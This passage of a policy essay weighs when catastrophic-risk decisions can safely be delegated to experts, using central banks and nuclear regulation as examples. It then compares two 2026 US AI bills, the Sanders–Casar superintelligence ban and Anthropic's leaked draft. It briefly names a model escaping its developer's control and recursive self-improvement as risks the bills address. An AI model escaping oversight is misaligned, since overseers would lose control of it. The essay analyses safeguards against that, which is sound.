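Citizens can also lose control without any change to the constitution. In a passage from his book quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, an American foreign policy website, Dahl argues that if most people do not know enough "to understand the terms on which we can safely delegate", they have in practice given control away, whatever the law says. He thought this had already happened with nuclear weapons.

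The website's objection is that Dahl asks society to adjust to the weapons, when governments should abolish them. Abolition would remove this particular problem, but citizens would still depend on specialists for decisions about reactors, pathogens and AI.

Central banks are the usual example of successful delegation. Since 1997 the British government has set the Bank of England's inflation target, now 2 per cent, and a committee at the bank has set interest rates to meet it. The government gave up control of interest rates partly because ministers are tempted to cut them before elections. In a 1993 study of rich countries, the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation without slower growth. Independence may not have caused the lower inflation, since countries that particularly dislike inflation may also be more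 willing to make their central banks independent.

The arrangement is safe for three reasons:

- The aim is narrow. The bank cannot decide that a war or a new railway would be good for Britain.
- The results are visible. Inflation reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022, and the governor had to write to the finance minister to explain why the bank had missed its target.
- Parliament can change the law, and in extreme circumstances the Treasury can take back control of interest rates for a time.

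Some delegations of authority are harder to reverse than others. The European Central Bank also aims for 2 per cent inflation, but every EU member state would have to agree to change the bank's mandate, which makes the delegation much closer to permanent.

Authority can also be too easy to take back from experts. American law gives members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission fixed five-year terms so that they can make unpopular decisions about safety. In June 2025 the president dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. Commissioners who expect to be dismissed for an unwelcome decision have little reason to use the independent judgement that Congress wanted.

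Decisions about catastrophic risk meet the three conditions to very different degrees:

| Decision | Narrow aim | Visible results | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting interest rates | Yes | Yes, usually within two years | Mostly |
| Licensing a reactor | Partly: "adequate protection" | Small failures often, meltdowns rarely | The licence, but not a meltdown |
| Approving a pathogen experiment | Partly | Laboratory accidents sometimes, pandemics rarely | Not after publication or an escape |
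| Letting the public download a powerful AI model | No agreed aim | Some misuse, but perhaps not the worst harm in time | No, because others keep copies |
| Starting a nuclear war | No | Only afterwards | No |

Experts can therefore safely decide many smaller questions, such as how often to test a reactor's pumps or which laboratory is secure enough for an experiment. The largest decisions meet none of the three conditions. The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* points out that if leaders start a nuclear war that nobody else wants, citizens cannot contest or reverse the decision.

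The irreversibility of nuclear war is a reason to require any single person or small group to get other people's agreement before starting one. It is not by itself a reason to prefer elected politicians to experts, because politicians cannot reverse a nuclear war either. Politicians should still decide how much risk is tolerable, because that is a choice of values and because voters can at least remove them for a reckless policy before the disaster happens.

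### Two American proposals on AI

In the autumn of 2026, two proposed laws differed greatly on who should be able to stop a dangerous AI model. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar issued before the full text of their bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban such systems and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026),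 companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it. A board of experts would advise the department. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

Anthropic's draft bill would allow a model's release unless the Commerce Department persuaded a federal court to stop it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that there would have to be a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion of damage or of the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

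| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | Congress, through a ban | Congress, by listing narrow grounds for blocking a model |
| Who judges a particular model | The new department | A federal judge |
| Who has to make the case | The company | The government |
| What happens until they do | The company cannot release the model | The company can release it |
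| What outside experts do | Advise the department | Check models and report imminent risks within 72 hours |

Elected legislators appear to make the main decision themselves under the Sanders and Casar bill, but its ban also covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), a critical opinion article in a libertarian magazine, notes that one of the six listed traits is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The bill's sponsors said in September that existing models can automate research. Either the law would ban the leading models at once, or officials would have to decide which models count, which would give them and their expert board much more power than the word "ban" suggests.

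Congress could reduce this problem by defining the traits through published tests and voting on the thresholds itself. It would still need specialists to design and update the tests.

Anthropic's draft bill would leave technical judgements to people with no special knowledge of AI. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that judges would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or outside evaluators. American courts have usually deferred on technical questions. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said that judges should be most deferential when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

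There are good reasons to involve a judge. According to Hashim, Anthropic has been a target of a capricious administration, and an official who could block any model without giving evidence could punish a company for its politics. A judge can demand evidence from both sides and publish the reasons. But the draft directs the court to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not direct the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

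The word "imminent" also sets a high bar. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) defined catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk", in line with state law. A model that might help someone build a biological weapon over the next two years could meet that definition without posing an imminent risk. If a judge also required the disaster to be more likely than not, the government could not block a model with a 20 per cent chance of causing one. That threshold makes sense only if blocking a safe model is about as harmful as releasing a dangerous one.

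Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the companies they check, so long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expects them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, would set standards for evaluators and license them. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set such standards, and some state laws on AI safety would lose their force. The arrangement would still be delegation in Dahl's sense because Congress could repeal the law, but only Congress could correct a mistake in it.

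Neither text is likely to become law as it stands. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the ban unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and the bill will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. Casar said in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, should be a priority for the next Congress and might attract Republicans. Anthropic said in October that it would rewrite its wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

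American aviation law offers a compromise between the two. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft at once and defend the decision later. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, and allowed it to fly again in November 2020. The agency had relied too heavily on Boeing's staff when it certified the aircraft, and many other countries grounded the plane before the agency did, so expert regulators also need outside checks. For AI, Congress could set the tolerable level of risk and let a specialist agency suspend a model for perhaps 30 days. The agency would then have to convince a court to extend the order. A mistaken suspension would cost the company a month of sales, but a court could not recall a model once people had copied it.
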